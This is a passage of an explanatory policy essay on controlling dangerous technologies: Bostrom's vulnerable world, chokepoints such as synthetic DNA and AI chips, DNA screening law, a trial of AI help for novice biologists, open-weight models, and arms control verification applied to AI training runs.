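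The United States could limit its losses by having its ban expire if China kept developing the technology. It would still lose some of its lead, but China would need time to catch up, and the two governments could use that time to negotiate. If China thought the danger was small, though, an American ban would just give it a chance to take the lead.

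## How many actors can do it and what they need

How many actors can carry out a dangerous act depends on the skill, money, materials and time it takes. Only states have built nuclear weapons, because building one takes a large team of specialists, a great deal of money, rare materials and usually years of work. One skilled person with a laptop can write a computer virus. The number matters because the United States and China can at least negotiate with each other about superintelligence, while negotiation is no use against thousands of unknown people.

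### Five states or 100,000 people

Suppose five states could cause a disaster, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Now suppose 100,000 people could cause the same disaster, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year. Each person is a thousand times less likely to cause it than each state, but the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. Over ten years, the risk is about 5% from the states and 63% from the people.

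Deterrence and diplomacy suit the five states because other governments know who they are, can watch them and can threaten to retaliate. Their leaders usually want to survive and stay in power, so threats and offers can influence them, and winning over one of the five removes a fifth of the risk.

When 100,000 people could carry out an act of mass murder, winning over one of them has no noticeable effect on the risk, and nobody knows whom to approach. Threats also work badly, because someone prepared to commit mass murder may not mind being caught or killed. Controlling what these people need is more effective. If the act requires a material that only 1,000 of them can get, the yearly risk falls from 9.5% to 0.1%, and nobody has to work out who the dangerous ones are. The fall will be smaller if the most determined people are also the best at getting the material. Such controls work less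 well against states, which can often make what others refuse to sell them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Atomic bombs rely on the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

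In this imaginary history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to make it too. To persuade them not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would guess why. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

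Bostrom starts from the premise that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that creates this danger. Bostrom regards whether it does as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

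The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easily made nuclear weapons. Protective technologies improve too, and no invention has yet destroyed the civilisation that made it. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a civilisation that had made such an invention might not have survived to discuss it.

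The next premise is that the world is currently in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

It is unclear how many people have both the wish and the ability to cause mass destruction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither is known to have killed anyone with one. If a weapon could be made from glass and batteries, ability would hardly limit who could make it. It would be a much greater limit if the weapon took five semi-skilled people a year to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if that year's work produced a single bulky nuclear bomb, but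 he expects civilisation would last only a few years if it produced a germ that could kill billions from one release. A technology that makes extreme harm moderately easy can therefore be as dangerous as one that makes moderate harm extremely easy.

Bostrom divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types. Only Type-1 depends on large numbers of people gaining access to mass destruction.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
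|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would win | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
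| 0 | A technology that seems safe has a hidden, devastating flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution beforehand |

The third premise is that milder remedies cannot deal with every vulnerability. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself. Controlling materials fails if they are already everywhere. Changing people's motives would achieve little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

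Bostrom is considering an unknown technology that might take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span four powers of ten, halving makes the difference in about 7.5% of cases. It has a much larger effect in the example of 100,000 dangerous people, where it would nearly halve the risk, because an attempt is rare and one is enough for disaster.

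One objection is that governments need remedies only for the dangerous technologies that actually appear, and controls on bomb materials have kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists for more than 70 years. Bostrom accepts much of this. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, and delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. He maintains only that such measures would not cover every case.

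Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls requires both policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. To illustrate the policing, he describes a world where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. A state that refused to take part could be a haven for attackers, so other states would have reason to force it. Bostrom also warns against waiting for a black ball to appear, because such a system would take years to build and there might be only days of warning.

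This remedy could keep a tyrant in power indefinitely. A world government would also be a single point of failure, with no independent country left to show a better way. Hanson also warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom concedes these dangers and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them. He claims only to have found a reason in favour of the remedy, which is stronger the more likely it is that the urn contains a black ball.

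This makes the conclusion more modest than it first appears, and it does not seem enough to justify building a worldwide surveillance state now. Such a state would certainly do harm, possibly permanent, to protect against an invention that may not exist. The argument is more useful as a warning about what options governments would have left if a dangerous technology needed nothing scarce.

### Three chokepoints

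A chokepoint is a scarce input or supplier that an activity depends on and through which someone can control that activity. Bomb material, made-to-order DNA and advanced AI chips are all chokepoints, but they differ in how many organisations hold them.

| Chokepoint | Who holds it | Does one state control it? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Nine nuclear-armed states and a few others | No, but each can guard its own stock | Cheaper or smaller enrichment plants |
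| Made-to-order DNA | More than 700 suppliers in many countries | No, though American rules could affect about half of orders | Machines that let laboratories make their own |
| Advanced AI chips | A few companies, mainly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | No, but the United States has the most influence | Chinese production, or AI that needs fewer chips |

Bomb material has been the most durable of the three. Enriching uranium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Bostrom worries that laser isotope separation might use less energy and space. He would discourage research on it because he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth the risk.

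The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States can restrict exports of American designs and technology, but it needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to control the whole supply chain. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so smuggling a few makes little difference. These controls will become less effective as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips. They also mainly limit training, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

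A single small order of synthetic DNA could matter. Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA for work on vaccines, medicines and crops. They send a supplier the sequence they want and receive the physical molecule. The supplier can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns information on a computer into genetic material. They mention that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly checked the buyer.

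Customers could bypass the suppliers by using benchtop machines to make DNA in their own laboratories. The Institute for Progress says in *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* that future machines may be much more capable and easier to obtain than today's. Manufacturers could build screening into them, which the institute thinks can work even without an internet connection. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone than let anybody buy a machine.

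### The law on DNA orders

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began voluntarily. Companies started using screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government published guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024, the Biden administration decided that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left suppliers unsure what the rules were, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

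The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by the journal *Science*, federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by mid-October 2027.

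Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has none. Esvelt hopes suppliers will decide to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that, for the many benchtop machines already in use, the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also not received enough money for the work.

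Only Congress can close the gap for privately funded buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by the security non-profit NTI. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January, would order the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations. Congress has not passed the bill, though it has support from both parties and much of the industry. In June the heads of major AI companies joined scientists and former officials in calling for mandatory screening, a campaign described in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

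The European Union has no law on buying synthetic DNA, as Euronews (2026) reported in June. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain published detailed but voluntary guidance in October 2024.

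China has no national screening rule, but some of its largest suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. These companies want foreign customers and a good reputation, so they have reason to screen even without a law. A small supplier that sells only within China does not have the same incentive.

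American customers buy 30% to 40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That estimate seems too optimistic for the November policy, since a supplier can still sell to privately funded Americans without approval. It is a better estimate of what a law covering all buyers might achieve.

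### When one supplier does not screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because the largest suppliers commonly screen and some others may do so without advertising it. In many poorer countries, suppliers do not screen because nobody has asked them to and it costs money.

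A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster, which takes business from careful suppliers. A would-be attacker can also buy from it. As with laboratory safety, everyone's protection depends heavily on the least careful actor.

A careless supplier is most useful to attackers who know which one it is. Suppose four out of five suppliers screen perfectly and the fifth doesn't screen at all. An attacker who knows which one is careless succeeds every time, while one who chooses at random has a 20% chance on the first order. If refusals have no consequences, an attacker choosing at random can keep trying, and the chance of success rises to 67% after five attempts. If the supplier reports the first refused order and the police stop the attacker, the chance stays at 20%. Screening is therefore much more effective if suppliers report suspicious orders, which the proposed EU law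 would require.

For this reason, Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants screening policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists this as one of its goals for 2030, along with screening by more than 80% of suppliers. The American policy may make this harder, because researchers need to know which suppliers are approved, and attackers could use the same information to narrow their search for the others.

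Even suppliers that screen can be fooled. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered parts of the 1918 influenza genome. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent what it asked for, including 12 of 13 members of the industry consortium. More laws will help only if screening also improves. Sentinel Bio aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

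*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the treaty already obliges member countries to require screening. If that is right, most governments are not meeting that obligation, since few have even proposed a law.

### Can AI replace the missing skill?

An attacker with the right materials still needs to know how to use them. Much of a biologist's skill, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when something has gone wrong, comes from practice. If AI could teach these skills to beginners, many more people could make dangerous pathogens.

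In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The study had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

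Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be chance. Among AI users, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. AI users also got further on average in most procedures. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

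Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and their confidence in its usefulness fell during the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because beginners don't know enough to recognise a model's wrong answers.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. With the lower success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even a modest effect could matter if many people have access. In the earlier example, if AI raised the number of people able to cause a disaster from 100,000 to 140,000, the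 yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to about 13%.

The participants also had advantages that an attacker would lack. The researchers gave them a working laboratory and all the materials, and didn't ask them to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial tested only beginners. A trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and might gain more from its help.

The biggest open question is whether practical skill is still such a strong barrier. AI has improved greatly since the trial ended in August 2025. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, people have become better at using them, and software can increasingly direct laboratory robots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. To find out, someone would need to repeat the trial with current models.

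### What open-weight release does to control

Most people use the leading AI models over the internet. The model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so every request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, ban users, fix a flaw for everybody at once or withdraw the model. A government that wants to change how the model behaves has only one company to deal with, even though the model may have hundreds of millions of users.

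An open-weight model is one whose learned parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they ask, and can train it further so that it no longer refuses requests. If somebody later discovers a dangerous ability in the model, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the copies people already have.

Suppose five companies each keep a dangerous model on their own computers, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of letting someone cause a disaster with it. The combined risk is about 0.5% a year. If one of them publishes its model and 100,000 people run it, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a disaster, the risk from that release alone is about 9.5% a year. The people who download the model pay none of its training cost, which may have been hundreds of millions of dollars.

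A government can test a model or forbid its release before the developer publishes it. After publication, it can punish misuse and order websites to remove the files, but it cannot expect to find every copy. It also has no direct power over foreign developers, and a model released in one country can be downloaded in any other. A national ban on publishing dangerous models therefore protects a country only if every foreign developer with a similar model withholds it.

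The largest open models need expensive hardware, so not everyone can run them at release, and users who rent the hardware depend on cloud companies that can refuse them. Hardware becomes cheaper, though, so more people can run the same model each year. Open models also have benefits. Researchers can examine them, hospitals can use them without sending patients' records to another company, and countries can avoid depending on a few foreign suppliers. These benefits may well justify publishing a model that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities. But a developer has to judge this before release, without knowing what users will later build on the model.

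Physical chokepoints matter more once a capable model is public. Someone who plans a biological attack with an open model still needs genetic material, and a DNA supplier may be the last company able to refuse the order.

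## Whether violations can be seen

A country that gives up a technology because its rival has promised to do the same needs some way to check that the rival has kept the promise. This checking, called verification, can give a suspicious government the confidence to hold back in an assurance game. It also discourages cheating, since a country that expects its rival to notice has less to gain.

### How proof gives away secrets

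Countries seldom give foreign inspectors unrestricted access, although doing so could in principle prove that they were keeping an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that this access may also help a rival win a war. An inspector who visits a military base to check that it has no banned missiles also sees the base's defences.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and a rival wants to prevent it. The rival needs a high enough chance of detecting an attempt to make the first state prefer to comply. But inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would gain more by using the information to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

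Suppose the agreement is worth 10 points to the state that could arm. Each secret attempt uses up 1 point and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60 points, so it gains the state 5 points on average, before counting the possible loss of the agreement. The state loses the agreement if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if its rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If τ is the chance of detecting such an attempt, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), and cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches about 44%. For a weapon worth 90 points, τ would have to be about 78%. If inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would expose too many secrets, the two states can reach an agreement on the 60-point weapon but not on the 90-point one.

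Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, because they could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Some agreements don't need inspectors. In the 1920s the great powers limited their battleships by treaty and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

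Iraq in the 1990s had a more personal reason to keep inspectors out, which was Saddam Hussein's safety. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct the inspectors sent to confirm this. They wanted to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his security. Meanwhile the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not threatened his security. That is hard to prove, but recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried about how inspections would affect the regime's security.

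### Which technologies are hardest to monitor

Almost every weapon is closely related to some civilian technology, so inspectors often have to work out what a technology is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to agree on limits.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. A battleship's heavy guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a rival needs more access to detect cheating.

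Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be higher when the technology is cheap and has many uses. High integration makes it more dangerous for a country to admit inspectors, because an inspector at a drone factory, for example, may also learn about many other weapons and commercial products. Nuclear plants have few uses and usually stand apart from other facilities, so an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

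Combining the two features gives four predictions.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is it widely used? | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites |
| Yes | Yes | Agreements with few or no inspections, to protect secrets | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| No | No | Agreements with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
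| No | Yes | A "dead zone" with no workable agreement | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. Some changed over time, so the list covers 29 episodes. States reached agreements in both episodes with the best prospects, but in only one of the five in the dead zone. The results in between were mixed, as predicted. States made agreements on some technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses (nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons), but not on others (early firearms, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles). They often made agreements on technologies that are easy to distinguish and have many uses, but avoided or restricted inspections. Eight of these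 agreements relied entirely on each country's own intelligence.

The pattern fits the theory well, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 29 episodes suggests. The scores are qualitative judgements, and when features point in different directions, a researcher has to decide which matters most. Knowing how the negotiations ended may also influence the scoring. Only two episodes have the best prospects, and both involve rockets or satellites. Limits on airships, railway guns and torpedoes provide little evidence, because the winners of wars imposed them on the losers.

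The list also contains only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe say that semiconductors and high-performance computers would both count as hard to distinguish and widely used. They leave both out because states have had little reason to limit them, so the lack of a treaty would have made the theory look more successful than it is. That was fair, but it means the evidence comes from technologies quite unlike a data centre.

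### Missiles in silos and weapons in orbit

Long-range missiles became easier to control once they no longer looked like space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites, but the military and space programmes shared rockets and launch facilities. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

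By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was moving its missiles into underground silos. Space rockets were getting larger, still used liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell missiles from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

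Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, although Vaynman also co-wrote the study that credits the silos. The American intelligence report of 1971 supports the silo explanation, since it cited physical differences between the rockets, not better cameras. Both changes were probably necessary, because silos would have made little difference if nobody could photograph them, and photographs of launch sites were not enough while the sites served both purposes.

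Satellites could not reliably track intermediate-range missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. From 1986 negotiators worked on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked. These inspections made the 1987 treaty possible, which suggests that good design can ease the conflict between transparency and security.

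An agreement can lapse even if it is easy to monitor. New START, the last binding arrangement for the United States and Russia to check each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), although missile silos are no harder to recognise than they were in the 1970s.

Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify as satellites became more capable and more widely used. In the 1960s satellites were few and did a narrow range of jobs, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began to use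 them too.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites. The Americans refused but could not prove that the Shuttle was harmless, and they feared that Soviet satellites might be disguised weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

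The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, though some historians blame their failure on the collapse in relations that followed it. In June 1979, the same two governments had signed a second SALT agreement on missiles. The comparison is useful because the politics were the same and only the technology differed. It doesn't prove that verification was the only obstacle, since a government that wants to keep a weapon can use doubts about verification as an excuse.

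### A treaty without inspectors

Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone with an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention has no inspectorate, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide its violation.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for limiting AI, gives the example of a fermenter. The same vessel can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, so inspectors would need to look closely and might learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Later talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed for political reasons as well, including disputes over export controls and research into defences against germs. The chemical industry also has many trade secrets, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors. Chemical companies had pressed for limits on what those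 inspectors could see.

Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because its verification is so poor. This seems too generous, because they predicted that severe information problems would doom agreements of this kind, and a theory is hard to disprove if both failed talks and a signed treaty count as confirmation. A more modest version fits the facts better. States may sign an agreement they cannot verify if they think they are giving up little, as the United States did with germ weapons, but they should not expect it to stop a rival that sees an advantage in cheating.

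### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were both interested in banning all nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad. Underground tests were harder because instruments could not always tell them apart from earthquakes, and only a visit to the site could settle doubtful cases. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three visits a year, while the United States had lowered its demand to seven by February, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

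Earlier, American officials had usually asked for 20 visits. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the number came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose ten of those 100 were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test site. The chance of catching at least one test would be 27% with three visits, 53% with seven and 90% with 20. For a single secret test, the chances would be only 3%, 7% and 20%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

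This kind of calculation cannot settle whether 53% is enough and 27% is too little, because that depends on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union, how much the threat of discovery would deter it, and how dangerous the world would be without a treaty. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought having no treaty was the greater risk. Under the previous president, Secretary of State Christian Herter had been willing to accept an imperfect system, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. President Kennedy was willing to consider six visits or even five.

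Opponents of a ban also used technical uncertainty to argue against it. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley, drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, writes that opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret and how much a country could lose if caught. Both sides could cite real science, but they could not use it to settle how much risk to accept.

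The negotiators may never have been as close as the figures of three and seven visits suggest. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Soviet officials left two informal conversations in 1962, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four visits. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev also disliked having any foreign inspectors in the country. He later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had much the same fear between the wars. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three visits. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but let both sides continue testing underground.

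### What outsiders can see of an AI training run

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. The chips come from a few suppliers and need a great deal of power, cooling and cabling, so a large training run is easier to notice than most software projects.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail, because an inspector might need to read a system's code to tell what it was for, and because AI will have uses almost everywhere. Daley considers a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop, but each would get a warning of what the other was building. That might be worth having if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a country that did expect this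 would have little reason to warn its rival.

Satellites can find a large data centre, but it is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for measuring power, heat and network traffic, which gives some clues about how the chips are being used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place.

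*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips, use cameras to make sure nobody moved them, and check the operator's records of how each chip had been used. The operator would then have to show that any unaccounted-for chip time was too little to complete a banned run.

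Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips can account for 95% of its work over 90 days. That leaves 45,000 chip-days unexplained. If a banned training run needs 500,000 chip-days, the centre cannot have done it alone. But 12 such centres would have 540,000 unexplained chip-days between them, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

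*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways to check large-scale AI computing. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors such as power meters. Unless much more research is done on these, a state could probably get round them. For example, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026, security features on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once.

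### Secrets in the data centre

To check that a training run was below the limit, a foreign monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre had, how they were connected and how busy they were. Daley points out that this could also reveal how quickly a country can put its computing power to use, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work. Even a series of brief reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) raises the same concern about new technologies in general, that the information a state uses to check an agreement can also help it in other ways. Advances in AI make this worse, because a rival could store the reports and extract more from them later with better models.

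Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, so its rival will be less certain that it is complying. The agreement's opponents in the rival country will then demand more access, as opponents of the test ban did, which will make the first government more afraid of spying.

One way to slow this down is to design equipment that reveals little beyond whether a country has kept the rule, as the sensor at the missile factory did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre to record a digital fingerprint of the traffic without revealing its contents. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a protected facility for checking. This would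 make it harder to run a secret job and get the results out over the cables. The system is still a proposal, though a small team of engineers might build a demonstration device in a few months. Daley considers it unproven that any such system could protect a country's secrets from another state.

Monitoring also has to be fast. A secret missile force takes years to build, so a rival that discovers it halfway through has time to respond. If inspectors discover a secret training run only after the developer has finished it and copied the model, the discovery is still useful but comes too late to warn anyone.

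### Why computing power is a weakening measure

A limit on computation controls what AI can do only indirectly. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could legally build a model that once required eight times the permitted computation, and even perfect monitoring would find no violation. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to agree on each reduction, and each would bring more companies and data centres under inspection.

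Models can also become more capable after training. Many now reason at length before they answer, and giving them more computation at that stage can improve their answers. Daley notes that this can add new abilities without a new training run. An agreement that covers only training would not cover these abilities, so its members might also want to monitor how companies use their models.

Monitoring the use of finished models would be much harder than monitoring their training. A large training run has a beginning and an end, whereas data centres run finished models all day for hospitals, banks and armies. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the more AI's abilities depend on computation at the time of use, the harder it is to tell dangerous activity from ordinary business, and the more secrets an inspector would see. Daley still thinks it is reasonable to monitor training runs for now, as long as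 the parties expect to change what they measure.

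## How far one country's enforcement reaches

Detecting a violation abroad helps only if somebody can then stop or punish it. A state's police cannot operate in another country without that country's consent, but the state can affect what people do there in other ways, a power called extraterritorial reach. It can prosecute its citizens when they come home, keep companies out of its market, or stop selling foreigners something they need. It can also ask the other country's police and courts for help.

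### A cloning law that follows French citizens

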